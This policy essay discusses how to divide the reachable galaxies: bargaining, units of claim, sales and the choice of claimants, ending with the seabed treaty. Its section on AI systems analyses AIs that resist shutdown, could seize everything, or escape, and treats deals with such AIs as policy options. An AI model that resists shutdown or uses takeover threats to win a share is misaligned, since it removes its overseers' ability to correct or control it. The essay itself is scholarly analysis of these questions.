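Secrets can cause a race even if a split acceptable to both sides certainly exists. Suppose B may have a hidden fleet, which would raise its expected share from 0.4 to 0.6 and the smallest share it would accept from 0.32 to 0.48. A makes one final offer. If A offers 0.48, B accepts with or without a fleet, and A keeps 0.52. If A offers 0.32, B accepts only if it has no fleet, leaving A with 0.68. If B has a fleet, it refuses, and the resulting race is worth only 0.32 to A. The low offer is better for A on average if A thinks the chance of a fleet is below 44%. At 25%, the low offer is worth 0.59 to A, compared with 0.52 for the high offer, so a rational A would accept a one-in-four risk of a race.

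Better information doesn't always make war less likely. Powell's example is Britain in 1939. As it learned more about Hitler's aims, it grew more confident that he was an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy, and war became more likely.

Indivisible goods are a smaller obstacle, since there are billions of galaxies to share out. The problem is more likely to arise with something like control of the Sun, which might decide everything else. Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because the parties can pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to allocate construction contracts. But politics can rule such solutions out. He doubts, for example, that anyone before the Franco-Prussian war thought of letting the rival candidates for the Spanish throne alternate.

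If A and B drew lots for the Sun, with a 0.6 chance for A and 0.4 for B, both would expect to do better than by racing. But if B lost the draw, it would have nothing, while a race would still be worth 0.32 to it, so it would be tempted to ignore the result. Powell therefore treats indivisibility as a commitment problem, because a worthwhile agreement exists but the parties cannot bind themselves to keep it.

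A party that is certain to win has little reason to bargain. It faces no risk, so even if it dislikes risk, it will accept no less than 1 − w, conceding at most what the race would waste. That is probably very little, since a party without a serious rival need not hurry. Such certainty may not be rare. Sandberg finds that the richer of two mature groups takes everything, a result that depends on each side seeing what the other is doing. Inspections thorough enough to correct overconfidence could therefore also reveal that one side is certain to win. The other side would then have to rely on the winner's generosity, although a winner that cared even slightly about the loser could give it 20,000 galaxies, only a millionth of the total.

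### Signing and complying

A party should sign if it prefers its agreed share to a race in which everyone takes part. But once B has signed and stood down, A can launch alone, which is better for A than such a race. A might sign for a share of 0.6 and still break the agreement if a secret launch would win it 0.9.

Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. They would agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other to do it.

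Such doubts can prevent negotiations from starting. Fearon, in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, observes that the Allies demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943, in large part because they did not believe anyone could enforce a deal with Hitler. For the same reason, B gains nothing from a signed promise of 0.4 of the universe if it expects A to launch anyway, or to demand more once A has grown stronger.

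## What a claim is, how claims are allotted and whether they can be sold

Promising B 0.4 of the universe does not specify which galaxies B would own, how to measure that share, or whether B could later sell it to A. The parties have to settle these details before launch, since every probe needs a destination.

People on Earth own some things and leave others, such as air, in common. In *Property Rights in Space*, Friedman suggests working out why before choosing legal rules for a space economy. Part of the reason must be that owners and neighbours need to know where a piece of property ends. They can mark the edge of a field, but not of a volume of air, because air moves. Claims to galaxies would be hard to define for a similar reason, since galaxies also move and nobody has a full list of them.

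### What the parties could own

A claim could be to named galaxies, a sector of the sky, a shell of space between two distances from Earth, or a percentage of everything, or it could be a chance in a lottery. A good unit is easy to measure, protects owners if their part turns out to be poor, and leaves few borders to fight over.

| Unit | What it takes to measure | Risk from unknown contents | Borders |
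|---|---|---|---|
| Named galaxies | A complete catalogue | Falls on each owner | Few, unless galaxies merge |
| Sectors of the sky | Angles | Small for large sectors, large for small ones | Long, and galaxies drift across them |
| Distance shells | Exact distances | Small for distant shells | Cut through galaxies |
| Percentage of everything | An agreed measure of value | Falls on everyone equally | None until it becomes places |
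| Lottery tickets | Counting | Falls on the winners | Same as for the prize |

Defining claims by named galaxies works best nearby, where everyone can agree on what Andromeda is and roughly what it contains. Light from a galaxy near the edge of the reachable universe left it billions of years ago, and a probe will need billions more to get there, so its owner would know only how it used to look. Even nearby galaxies can merge. Andromeda and the Milky Way may do so within ten billion years, and if A owned one and B the other, their stars would mix. A list of galaxies also leaves out the thin gas between them, which holds most of the universe's ordinary matter.

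A sector is a cone with its point at Earth, and the parties can define it without knowing what is inside. Spain and Portugal similarly divided lands they knew little about after Columbus came back in 1493. *Carving up the future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that they agreed on a dividing line in less than 15 months, although they had no maps and only "accounts of a single voyage" to go on.

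Two powers that each took half the sky would get nearly equal amounts of matter, because matter is spread almost evenly over very large distances. Small sectors would be much less fair. If eight billion people each received an equal patch of sky, the patches would be about eight arcseconds across (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) and would contain 2.5 galaxies on average. If galaxies were scattered at random, about 8% of people, or some 650 million, would get a patch with no galaxies.

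The borders of a sector must also be very precise. At 10 billion light years, an error of one arcsecond covers about 48,000 light years, half the width of the Milky Way. Galaxies also move. One drifting at a thousandth of the speed of light travels a million light years in a billion years, which could carry it into someone else's sector, so the treaty would have to assign each galaxy by its position on a fixed date.

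The LessWrong critic of the *AI 2040* epilogue suggests dividing space into shells 1,000 light years thick. People would allocate the first shell now and leave each further one to a later competition or civic process. The first shell would contain at most 17 million stars, or one for every 470 people. The outermost would contain about 3,600 galaxies. A galaxy the size of the Milky Way would span a hundred shells, so its stars could have a hundred different owners.

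Worse, shells bring back a reason to hurry. The edge of the reachable universe closes in by a light year every year, so the owner of the outermost shell would lose all of it within 1,000 years, while the owner of the innermost would lose nothing by waiting. The outermost owner would press for an early launch and the innermost would resist. Claims to named galaxies near the edge create the same conflict. If each party instead owns a percentage of everything, all of them lose the same one part in 5 billion of their claim each year, and they can agree more easily on when to launch.

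A percentage is therefore the best unit for the first agreement, but it doesn't specify which places each party may settle. The parties must decide whether a tenth means a tenth of the galaxies, the stars or the usable energy, and then convert each share into specific places. Giving everyone an equal piece of each galaxy would be absurd, because each person would own about 12 stars in the Milky Way and a dozen more in each of the other 20 billion galaxies, and would share every galaxy with eight billion other owners.

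Lottery tickets can be used to allot whatever doesn't divide evenly. If there are 20 billion galaxies and eight billion people, each person can have two, and a lottery can assign the remaining four billion.

### Turning shares into places

Suppose two parties, A and B, are dividing the reachable universe, which has a near region and a far one. A wants to stay in touch with its settlements, so it values the near region at 80 and the far one at 20. B cares less about contact and values them at 30 and 70. If they split both regions equally, each party gets 50. If A takes the near region and B the far one, A gets 80 and B gets 70, each by its own valuation.

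In divide-and-choose, one party divides the galaxies into two lots and the other picks one. If A divides without knowing what B wants, it should make two lots that it values equally, so that it does equally well whichever one B picks. For example, one lot could be five-eighths of the near region and the other everything else. B takes the second lot, which it values at 81, and A gets the first, which it values at 50. If A knows what B wants, it can put the whole near region and two-sevenths of the far region in one lot. B values the remaining lot at 50, half of the total, and will take it if A adds a little more. A keeps a lot that it values at almost 86.

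| Procedure | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each region to each party | 50 | 50 |
| One coin toss for everything | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| A divides without knowing B's values | 50 | 81 |
| A divides knowing B's values | just under 86 | just over 50 |
| A takes the near region, B the far one | 80 | 70 |

Divide-and-choose needs no judge, and it guarantees each side at least half by its own measure, provided the divider makes two shares it values equally. The chooser has the advantage if the parties know little about each other's preferences, but the divider has it if it knows its rival's preferences well, so A and B might argue over who divides.

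A lottery is simpler, but a single coin toss for everything leaves one of them with nothing. They would do better to toss for who picks a region first. Whoever wins, A ends up with the near galaxies and B with the far ones, because each prefers those. The lottery would matter more if both wanted the near region, because the loser would then get a region it valued less.

The parties could also report how much they value each region and let a formula equalize their totals. If both report honestly, A gives B one-eleventh of the near region and each gets 72.7. But A can gain by lying. If A claims to value the near region at 60 and the far one at 40, the formula gives A all of the near region and one-eleventh of the far one. A's true total rises to 81.8, while B's falls to 63.6.

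An auction discourages exaggeration. Suppose two parties, A and B, each have 100 tickets to divide between a near region and a far one, and the higher bid wins each region. Every ticket A bids on the near region leaves it one fewer for the far region, so if A outbids B on one, B must outbid A on the other. Each party gets a region, most likely the one it prefers.

If the parties bid in money instead, the richer one can win both regions. For example, if B is ten times as rich as A, B might pay 300 for the near region and 700 for the far one, while A would pay only 80 and 20. A would do better if the parties gave it half of each region before the auction, because B would then have to buy A's half. A would accept anything above 50 for it and B would pay up to 500, so A would end up richer but still have no galaxies.

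### The tickets and auction of *AI 2040*

The allocation in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* combines several of these devices. In the scenario, the United States and China hold back superintelligence until 2040. According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), superintelligent AIs afterward solve whichever philosophical problems have solutions, then work with human governments to plan the settlement of space. An auction determines who gets how many galaxies. Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed co-author, explains that the team moved this material out of the main story because policymakers in Washington might find it too strange.

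The scheme starts by giving everyone tickets. In a discussion of the scenario, which the AI Futures Project opened on the AI Alignment Forum, a reader estimated that one person's allotment would be worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxies. Delegates with superintelligent assistants negotiate the treaty behind the tickets. The treaty forbids slavery and torture everywhere, so there are limits on what owners can do with their claims.

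Holders can sell their claims. According to the LessWrong critic, they can exchange them for assets on Earth, and the resulting property rights are permanent. Some people buy up other people's galaxies, and ownership of the universe ends up reflecting the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI. The epilogue acknowledges that this creates a permanent underclass, though one that is rich by 2026 standards. The supplement discusses a waiting period before anyone may sell, but calls even that somewhat paternalistic. It also discusses releasing a tenth of the resources immediately, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium.

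A further tenth, or 2 billion galaxies, could go to people who behaved altruistically. A million winners would get 2,000 galaxies each, but a billion would get only two each, no more than an ordinary ticket holder. A large prize gives people a strong motive to look altruistic, and the critic expects them to game any test of altruism. The critic also thinks that people who face permanent inequality will try to get rich rather than behave well and hope for a prize. That seems right about most people, but a prize of 2,000 galaxies might still change the behaviour of the few who run AI companies or governments, whose actions matter most before a launch.

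The project's team doesn't put much weight on the details. One member replied in the AI Futures Project's discussion that in practice people should mostly leave such questions to the AIs, and that the team wrote out a concrete scheme to show what a solution might look like. The same member conceded that it may be very hard to make AIs good enough at philosophy for this. If the AIs aren't good enough, human delegates will have to choose the rules, and the rule on sales will have the greatest effect on who ends up owning what.

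### What a galaxy might cost

A rough estimate using figures from early 2026 prices an average galaxy at the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today. Its author has little confidence in it.

The world's assets are worth about $500 trillion. If buyers valued the 20 billion reachable galaxies as highly as everything else put together, each galaxy would cost $25,000. The price would be $13,000 if we count only the $260 trillion that people can readily invest. The low estimate is $250 per galaxy, or $5 trillion for all of them, which is 1% of the world's assets. This is based on the assumption that a later government would declare any cheaper sale unfair and cancel it.

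On these figures, an equal share of 2.5 galaxies would be worth between $625 and $62,500. The top figure equals the average wealth of everyone alive because it is based on galaxies being worth as much in total as all other assets. Most people own much less than the average, so selling a share could bring them anything from a small windfall to more money than they have ever had.

The upper figure of $25,000 assumes that all the galaxies are for sale. If most people kept theirs, buyers would compete for the few on offer and could push the price well above that. Location would also affect prices, because only about one galaxy in eight is close enough for a probe to send anything back. If buyers wanted only those and still spent $500 trillion, each would cost eight times as much, or $200,000, and the rest would be nearly worthless.

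The price could also depend on what the buyer plans to do with the galaxy. A seller who fears it will become a place of suffering would want more for it or refuse to sell. A buyer who accepted permanent audits that checked only for such suffering might pay much less.

The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, founder of Situational Awareness, said he was saving money to buy entire galaxies, according to Landymore (2026), in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*. At the estimated prices, a billion dollars would buy between 40,000 and 4 million of them. The speed of light limits where an owner can travel, and Landymore's headline mocks the plan for ignoring this, but someone who wants a galaxy full of happy strangers doesn't need to go there.

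The plan is more vulnerable to the objection that savings may not keep pace with the price. To do so, a saver's investments must grow as fast as the world's wealth, through a period when AI may change what produces wealth. Capital earns a return today because production requires it, which gives its owners bargaining power. If a small machine with the right instructions could one day build almost anything, the owner of an old factory might have very little bargaining power. Over long periods, owners also tend to lose their wealth to the people who manage it or to revolutionaries who seize it.

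*On owning galaxies* names Aschenbrenner among those who expect shares in AI companies to become tradable for moons and galaxies, and rejects that belief. One reply to the post defends the belief as a possibility worth planning for. According to the reply, nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned. An AI devoted to the moral good might redistribute all wealth, but it would be very hard to build, and companies have no reason to try. The reply considers it quite likely that AI will instead follow its company's specification in the spirit the company intended, as it does now, and such an AI might well leave existing property alone. This is a reasonable case for thinking about sales in advance, but it gives little reason to expect that today's savings will count.

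### Whether to allow sales

A division with saleable claims removes the reward for launching early but creates one for being rich when the sales begin. The critic compares this to a game of musical chairs in which everyone keeps whatever they hold when the music stops. People would take reckless bets, cut corners and oppose safety measures that might delay their payday. The supplement warns of a version of this problem, in which people who expect bargaining power to decide who gets what spend the crucial years competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. For A and B, a race to build the most profitable AI would come sooner than a race to launch and could be as dangerous.

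The critic's moral objection is more about length of life than luxury. A bigger mansion soon stops making anyone happier, but an extra year of life may be worth as much as the one before it. Even a mind that runs on a computer needs usable energy to live, and a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much of it as one. Differences in how much money people had in the decade when advanced AI arrived would therefore let someone with a thousand galaxies live roughly a thousand times as long as someone with one.

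This objection overstates how much one person could gain from owning widely scattered galaxies. To use the energy of a thousand galaxies on a single life, the owner would have to gather it before the expansion of space carried the galaxies out of reach of one another. In 150 billion years, only about 55 galaxies will still be reachable from here. The owner could instead live as many separate copies, but it is far from clear whether that would count as a longer life. The objection is stronger if the owner wants to support other people, since a thousand galaxies can certainly support more lives than one galaxy can.

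The critic adds that being rich by old standards doesn't protect people from dying of poverty. Famine and plague no longer kill many people in wealthy countries, but homelessness and untreated illness do. And politicians who repeat the argument that a permanent underclass is acceptable as long as its members are rich may leave out the condition.

The critic argues that free sale would concentrate ownership, citing Russia after the fall of the Soviet Union. Ordinary people there received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had gained control. But the reader who valued the tickets in the AI Futures Project discussion doubted that there would be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of holders, even if many cared little about their galaxies.

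Whether a small group could buy most of the galaxies depends on the price. Suppose nine people in ten would sell, and the richest 1% do all the buying. Then 80 million people would buy 18 billion galaxies, or 225 each. At $25,000 a galaxy, they would need $450 trillion, which is nearly all the world's assets, so the purchase couldn't happen. At $250, they would need $4.5 trillion, which is less than 1% of the world's assets. The purchase would then be easy, at about $56,000 per buyer.

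Sellers might accept a low price because a distant galaxy earns its owner nothing for millions of years, and many people don't plan that far ahead. But the Russians who sold their shares were often short of money, whereas *AI 2040* gives everyone a citizen's dividend that Alexander puts at $1.6 million a year by 2035. People with that income would have no urgent need to sell. A waiting period would give them time to find out what they own and might prevent the worst deals, though they could still sell once it ended.

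The critic would go further and make the shares inalienable, so that nobody could sell them, borrow against them or lease them out for a thousand years. American law already limits what people can do with Social Security benefits and most pension rights, many countries ban the sale of organs, and nobody can sell themselves into slavery. The critic accepts that a ban would block trades that benefit both sides, but thinks this is justified when people are selling their own future.

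If A and B each received half of both regions and those trades were blocked forever, they would have 50 each instead of 80 and 70. The critic expects owners to still find some use for every share, such as mining it and sending the output home, but that works only for the one galaxy in eight from which anything can be sent back.

The parties could get most of the benefit by allowing galaxies to be swapped for other galaxies but not sold for money. A could then exchange its far galaxies for B's near ones, but a rich buyer with only money to offer couldn't accumulate galaxies. They could also let people sell all but their last galaxy, so that nobody would end up with nothing. Someone with limited wants would lose very little by selling the rest. This rule wouldn't satisfy the critic, who objects to permanent inequality even when the poorest are very well off.

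Any limit on sales would be easy to evade. An owner could keep the title to a galaxy and, for a fee, let someone else write the instructions for the probes that settle it. In most of the reachable universe, the owner could never get a signal back from the probes, so the instructions would be worth more than the title.

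## Who should hold the claims

Before anyone can sell or lease a galaxy, the parties must decide who owns it. There are two reasons to give someone a claim. One is fairness, since nobody made the galaxies and many people have an equally good right to them. The other is that someone who gets nothing may wreck the agreement. The Pacific state of Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and no means of launching a probe, so fairness is the only reason to give it a share. A powerful AI with no feelings might get a share purely because the other parties fear it.

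The parties also need a reliable way to count claimants. If every state, person or faith gets the same fixed share, anyone who can turn one claimant into several gets more.

### States

States already sign treaties and inspect one another's weapons, and the first launch will probably come from a government or from a company that a government could stop. That makes them the easiest claimants to bring to a negotiation. How much each state gets depends heavily on the rule. On rounded figures for 2024, four countries would receive these numbers of galaxies:

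| Rule | United States | China | Nigeria | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share per state | 104 million | 104 million | 104 million | 104 million |
| Population | 850 million | 3.5 billion | 580 million | 25,000 |
| Economic output | 5.3 billion | 3.4 billion | 40 million | 11,000 |
| Military spending | 7.3 billion | 2.3 billion | 20 million | 0 |

Equal shares for all 193 members of the United Nations would give Tuvalu about 10,000 galaxies per person, but China only one for every 14 people. Equal shares would also reward countries for splitting up. If the United States became 50 countries, they would together hold 4.1 billion galaxies instead of 104 million.

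Dividing the universe by population treats people equally, but the countries able to launch might refuse. Suppose those countries are the United States and China, in the positions of A and B in the first bargaining example. If both value every galaxy equally, the United States needs at least 48% of the universe and China at least 32%, but by population they would get 4% and 18%. Meeting both minimums would leave a fifth of the universe for everyone else, or about 0.6 galaxies per person.

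The United States and China would accept smaller shares if they were cautious. With the square-root preferences described earlier, the United States would need 29% and China 13%. China would then accept a share based on population, but the United States would still want almost seven times its population share of 4%. It would accept 4% only if it thought its chance of winning the race was below about 23%.

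Powerful states would give up almost nothing by treating the smallest states fairly, because Tuvalu's share by population is only about a millionth of the reachable universe. They would give up far more to be fair to large, poor countries such as Nigeria, which would get 14 times as much if claims were divided by population rather than by economic output.

Economic power can also shift quickly. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of the American economy growing by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would have grown nine times as much as the Chinese one. Starting from 2024 figures, America's share of the two countries' combined output would rise from 61% to 94%. If output determined each country's share of the universe, the faster-growing country would want to delay signing and the slower-growing one would want to sign soon.

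In the *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China set the rules for AI, and Alexander describes other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". These countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and some of the wealth it produces, though Alexander admits that including them isn't strictly necessary. The AI Futures Project also has nations vote on which ways of training AI are unsafe, with votes "weighted by bargaining clout". A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that agreements between peers usually limit the use of force, and that nations would be reluctant to sign one that only provided a way to exercise it. The same objection applies to dividing galaxies, because if Nigeria gets little because it is weak today, it has little reason to respect the division once it can launch.

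The case for states also depends on governments using their claims for the benefit of their people. An autocrat might not, and a share based on population would reward an autocrat for ruling many people. States are short-lived compared with the claims. The United States turned 250 in 2026 and the People's Republic of China was founded in 1949, while probes would take billions of years to reach most of the galaxies. States can also break up, as the Soviet Union did into fifteen countries in 1991, so a treaty would need rules for who inherits a claim.

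### Living people

If people hold claims directly, they keep them when their country breaks up or changes its government. Dividing the reachable galaxies equally among eight billion people would give each person 2.5. *On Environmental Justice, Part II* defends equal division of rights to the natural world, and appeals to both respect for people as separate individuals and concern for the collective good. It allows unequal shares where they would relieve disadvantage. That exception would matter more for asteroids, which might help poor people within their lifetimes, than for galaxies that yield nothing for millions of years.

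Dividing the universe by wealth instead would produce very unequal shares. *If the stars were given out today* calculates that each dollar a person owns would bring 4.4 million stars. The two-fifths of people with less than $10,000 would average about 3% of a galaxy each. The 26 people with more than $50 billion would average about 5 million galaxies each, and together they would own more than one state would if all states received equal shares. The author finds it hard to imagine anyone being unsatisfied, since even 3% of a galaxy is 3 billion stars. But inequality matters more if less of the universe turns out to be within reach. If people could settle only the Milky Way, six people from the poorer group would have to share one star.

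Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* against equal shares for everyone. When many small owners each hold part of a resource, deals cost more and any one owner can block a project. They prefer medium-sized holdings with clear individual owners, even if those owners just got there first. They also doubt that early owners would stay dominant. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners who hoard a resource encourage others to invent substitutes, and democracies can break up companies that grow too powerful.

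These arguments are weaker for galaxies. A single landowner can block a railway that must cross a thousand farms, but the owner of a galaxy can use its 100 billion stars without anyone's permission. Nobody can invent a substitute for matter and energy in general, and no court could break up an owner whose machines control a well-defended galaxy. Letting people keep whatever they reach first would also restart the launch race.

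More seriously, individuals cannot launch probes or stop anyone else from launching them, so equal shares would need the consent of the same powers that might refuse a division by population. As a compromise, states could bargain over their totals and then divide them equally among their citizens. On the figures above, if the United States and China each valued every galaxy equally and took only the minimum they would accept, each American would get about 28 galaxies, each Chinese citizen 4.5 and each person elsewhere 0.6.

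*Carving up the future* opens by advising readers not to settle for less than three galaxies, slightly more than an equal share. It predicts that powerful groups will make the decisions under great time pressure, without most people taking part. But such groups may borrow from proposals others have already published. The first Geneva Convention began with a Swiss businessman who came upon the aftermath of a battle and wrote a book with proposals. The book led to a five-person committee and then an international conference.

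### Copies and rapid reproduction

Equal shares reward anyone who can create more people. A commenter on *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* pointed out that people could exploit later rounds of allocation by cloning themselves, or by having many children and secretly shaping them to share their aims. If each digital copy counted as another claimant, someone whose copies doubled every day would have more than eight billion after 33 days and could claim over half the universe.

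Ordinary reproduction would have the same effect more slowly. A group that made up 1% of the population and doubled every generation, while the rest of the population stayed the same size, would become the majority in seven generations. That takes roughly two centuries, so it would matter if the parties released some galaxies only after a thousand years.

The simplest remedy is to count everyone who exists on a fixed date. The parties must announce the date only after it has passed, or people will hurry to have children and make copies before it. The roughly 130 million babies born each year after that date would have to depend on gifts or inheritance. Unless people come to live much longer, nobody on the original list would still be alive after about 120 years. By then some families would have divided 2.5 galaxies among hundreds of descendants, while others would have passed on every share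 intact.

The critic of *AI 2040* suggests treating a person's clones as one holder. Copies would have to share the original's claim, so making them would bring no extra territory. Someone who made 99 copies would leave each with a fortieth of a galaxy. But a copy that has lived separately for a thousand years may disagree with the original about almost everything, and it never chose its small share. The parties would also have to decide how much someone must alter a copy before it counts as a new person. The critic also says that forcing children who aren't clones to share their parents' aims could violate the universal rights in the *AI 2040* epilogue.

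Goldstein and Salib consider the same problem for voting. If every AI had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could create the largest number of loyal voters. They suggest denying the vote to AIs built to obey a particular person, limiting AI reproduction, capping AIs' combined share of the vote, or requiring each new AI to vary randomly in its political outlook. Random variation would discourage people from making copies to gain supporters, since the copies might become opponents. It would not discourage someone who wanted more people to exist. Goldstein and Salib would put many of these rules in a constitution, so that an ordinary majority could not change them.

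### Value systems

People who care more about what happens in the galaxies than about who owns them might prefer to give claims to value systems. Each moral or religious outlook would get a share in proportion to its support. Utilitarians might fill their galaxies with happy lives, while environmentalists might leave theirs wild. A few dozen large holders could negotiate far more easily than eight billion people could, and believers in different countries could pool their resources.

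This assumes that the parties can identify a person's values and that most people have one main outlook. Surveys are cheap to run, but people can easily give false answers. Donations and religious attendance are harder to fake, but using them gives more weight to rich people and to outlooks that demand regular observance.

Any way of measuring support gives groups a reason to exaggerate theirs. Each extra member would bring a group 2.5 galaxies, worth between $625 and $62,500 at the prices estimated earlier, so the group could profit by paying people less than that to join. A government could order its citizens to register with the official faith. If the parties instead gave every outlook an equal share, sects would gain by splitting.

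The parties could let people divide 100 points among several outlooks, but even honest participants would have reason to distort their answers. Suppose someone values a galaxy devoted to happiness at 60 and one devoted to knowledge at 40. If every point adds the same amount of territory, this person does best to put all 100 points on happiness. If knowledge is everyone's second choice and everyone allocates points this way, knowledge gets no territory, even though everyone values it.

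This would be especially bad for the shared goods that Forethought wants people to fund together, because people might give all their points to private projects. The outlooks could correct this by trading after the division, but they would need the kind of agreement that the points were meant to replace.

Readers of *AI 2040* argued over whether some outlooks should get large shares. One objected that its ticket scheme would give much of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. This reader noted that about a quarter of the world is Muslim, but that figure doesn't show how many people in Islam or any other religion are fundamentalists. Another participant replied that the scenario bans slavery and torture and might add a right to leave. This participant argued that the alternative to tolerance is an all-out struggle over values, and that anyone who supports such a struggle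 is betting that the winner will be better than a tolerant system. They added that after many religious wars, agreeing to tolerate each other has worked better than most other settlements.

The first reader answered that such bans are nowhere near enough, and that large regions run by fanatics would still waste much of the good they could have contained. The other participant expected dogmatic settlers to change their beliefs within a few thousand years. But a third pointed out that believers could ask AI to keep them faithful, which could prevent the first holders' values from ever changing. The argument that tolerance would keep the peace is therefore much stronger than the argument that people would use their galaxies well. Excluding fanatics would also require someone to decide who they are, and any large group that expected to be excluded would have good reason to refuse the agreement.

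### AI systems

An AI might deserve a claim because it can suffer or flourish, or it might receive one in exchange for cooperating. The first reason could apply to an AI that is unable to threaten anyone, and the second to a dangerous AI that feels nothing.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that people would be safer if AIs could own property, make contracts and sue, as corporations can. In their model, people want to switch off an AI whose goals conflict with theirs, so the AI has reason to resist. Each side then does best by trying to disable or destroy the other, even though both would be better off at peace. A right not to be switched off wouldn't reliably solve this, because people could not credibly promise to respect it. With property and contract rights, an AI could trade, for example, a cancer cure for computing power, and a long series of such trades would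 be worth more to both sides than fighting.

This argument does not apply easily to claims to galaxies. Salib and Goldstein rely on small, repeated trades because no court could enforce one huge contract in which people and AIs promise not to destroy each other, since the victims of a breach would not be left to sue. Trading peace today for a galaxy that becomes useful in millions of years looks more like the huge contract than the small trades. A claim to a galaxy would probably work better as an addition to payments that an AI can use immediately.

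AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview, presents a case for AI property rights that doesn't depend on people having anything to trade. Assadi would give these rights to AIs whose goals are fairly consistent across situations, which he didn't think was true of current models. Such AIs could earn wages, refuse work and own land or shares, while people might live entirely off what they already own. Assadi thinks these AIs would avoid seizing human property because doing so would endanger their own. Similarly, the other 49 American states could amend the Constitution to take everything in Alaska, worth about a trillion dollars, but people elsewhere would fear being next.

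Daniel Filan, the host, objected that AIs could take property only from those who no longer produced anything useful. Assadi replied that most AIs would expect newer models to replace them, and would want to keep their savings then. Filan suggested that engineers might keep upgrading old AIs, since an AI is easier to inspect and alter than a human brain. Assadi asked why people could not be upgraded too, and raised the possibility of digital versions of humans.

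Assadi's argument works best while AIs and people still live close together and depend on the same markets. An AI that controls a well-defended galaxy has less to fear from a theft elsewhere, and may be too far away to ever hear of it. An AI might therefore respect human claims before launch but ignore them billions of years later.

The share needed to secure an AI's agreement depends on what it could gain by refusing. If an AI has a one-in-ten chance of taking everything, conflict would waste a fifth of the universe, and the AI values every galaxy equally, it should accept no less than 8%, or 1.6 billion galaxies. The number of copies doesn't affect this figure if they share a goal and act together. But copying matters a great deal for moral claims based on the number of minds. The parties could set aside a fixed portion for AIs, so that making more copies would reduce only other AIs' shares.

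*Introducing Plan A* proposes that people prepare to trade with AIs that escape or come close to escaping, instead of treating them purely as enemies. Such deals risk rewarding threats. A company might also build an AI that appeared to have independent goals and use it to collect a second share. Goldstein and Salib's proposal to exclude AIs that merely serve someone else would help prevent this, but only if inspectors could identify those AIs. An agreement could also let rival AIs work out their shares before launch.

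### Future people, animals and aliens

Future people perhaps have the largest moral claim, but they have no way to press it. Barrett and Schmidt's *Longtermist political philosophy* cites a conservative estimate of 100 trillion future people, more than 10,000 for each person alive today. If everyone got an equal share, each would have a five-thousandth of a galaxy, or 20 million stars. But nobody can assign these shares in advance, because the number of future people depends on what the first owners do. They might leave one galaxy wild and uninhabited, and settle another with more people than Earth will ever have.

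A trustee could hold a reserve for them instead. If the parties set aside a tenth of the reachable universe, or 2 billion galaxies, each living person's share would fall from 2.5 galaxies to 2.25. The trustee would need full title to the reserve, because leaving it unowned would encourage a race for it. Waiting would lose only a small share of the galaxies, since the expansion of space puts them out of reach slowly.

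It is harder to make sure the trustee acts for future people, because people who don't yet exist can't challenge it the way a child can eventually challenge a guardian. The trustee might be an elected council, a court or an AI with fixed instructions, and each would reflect its makers' ideas about what future people will want. The trustee would probably serve future people best by keeping choices open and releasing galaxies gradually. The *AI 2040* supplement's idea of allocating resources in stages would also give later generations a say, and the critic points out that they could fix mistakes between rounds.

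Forethought mentions taxes as another way to provide for shared purposes. A nightwatchman, the enforcing AI on each probe, might collect them for impartial moral purposes or defence against aliens. Unlike a reserve, a tax doesn't require the parties to set territory aside before they know what it will be for. But revenue from distant galaxies could never come back, so each region would have to spend its own.

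Animals would gain more from limits on everyone's behaviour than from territory. A tenth of the universe reserved for them would do nothing for animals that suffer in the other nine-tenths. Their trustees would also disagree about what to do with their share. Some would fill planets with forests and wildlife, while others would want to prevent the hunger and disease that wild animals would suffer there.

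Alien civilisations may already live in some of the galaxies that people would be dividing. They cannot sign the agreement, and nobody knows enough about them to represent them. When Spain and Portugal divided the non-Christian world between them, they exempted lands under Christian rulers, as *Carving up the future* notes, but gave other peoples no such protection. An advance division could exclude inhabited systems, but the first machines to arrive would usually belong to the claimant, who would lose the territory by reporting any inhabitants. Offering replacement territory from a reserve would remove much of the temptation to hide them, but only if the claimant's probes could still reach it. The reserve would have to include galaxies in every direction and at every distance from Earth.

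## The deep seabed: rules for minerals no one could yet mine

Governments have once before set territory aside for countries that could not reach it. A treaty they adopted in 1982 on deep-seabed minerals requires a company that wants to mine to offer two sites and give one up to developing countries or an international body. No deep-sea mining industry existed then or exists now, but one company is close to starting and wants its permit from the United States, which never joined the treaty.

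The minerals are in nodules, potato-sized lumps of manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper that lie loose on the mud four to six kilometres down. The main field is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. In 1978 a group of companies lifted about 800 tonnes of nodules in a trial, but metal prices soon fell and the companies lost interest.

### What "common heritage" means

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned the General Assembly of a scramble for the ocean floor among countries with the technology to exploit it. He proposed an international agency instead, and thought it could be earning $6 billion a year by 1975. Three years later the Assembly declared the deep seabed and its resources "the common heritage of mankind", with no country voting against.

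Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned that phrase into rules for the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. No state may claim any of this seabed, and rights to its minerals belong to mankind. The International Seabed Authority, which is made up of the treaty's members, exercises those rights on mankind's behalf. A company may mine only if it has a contract with the Authority and a member state sponsors it. The company owns the nodules it lifts, but not the seabed they lay on. The Authority must share its income fairly, with particular regard to developing countries.

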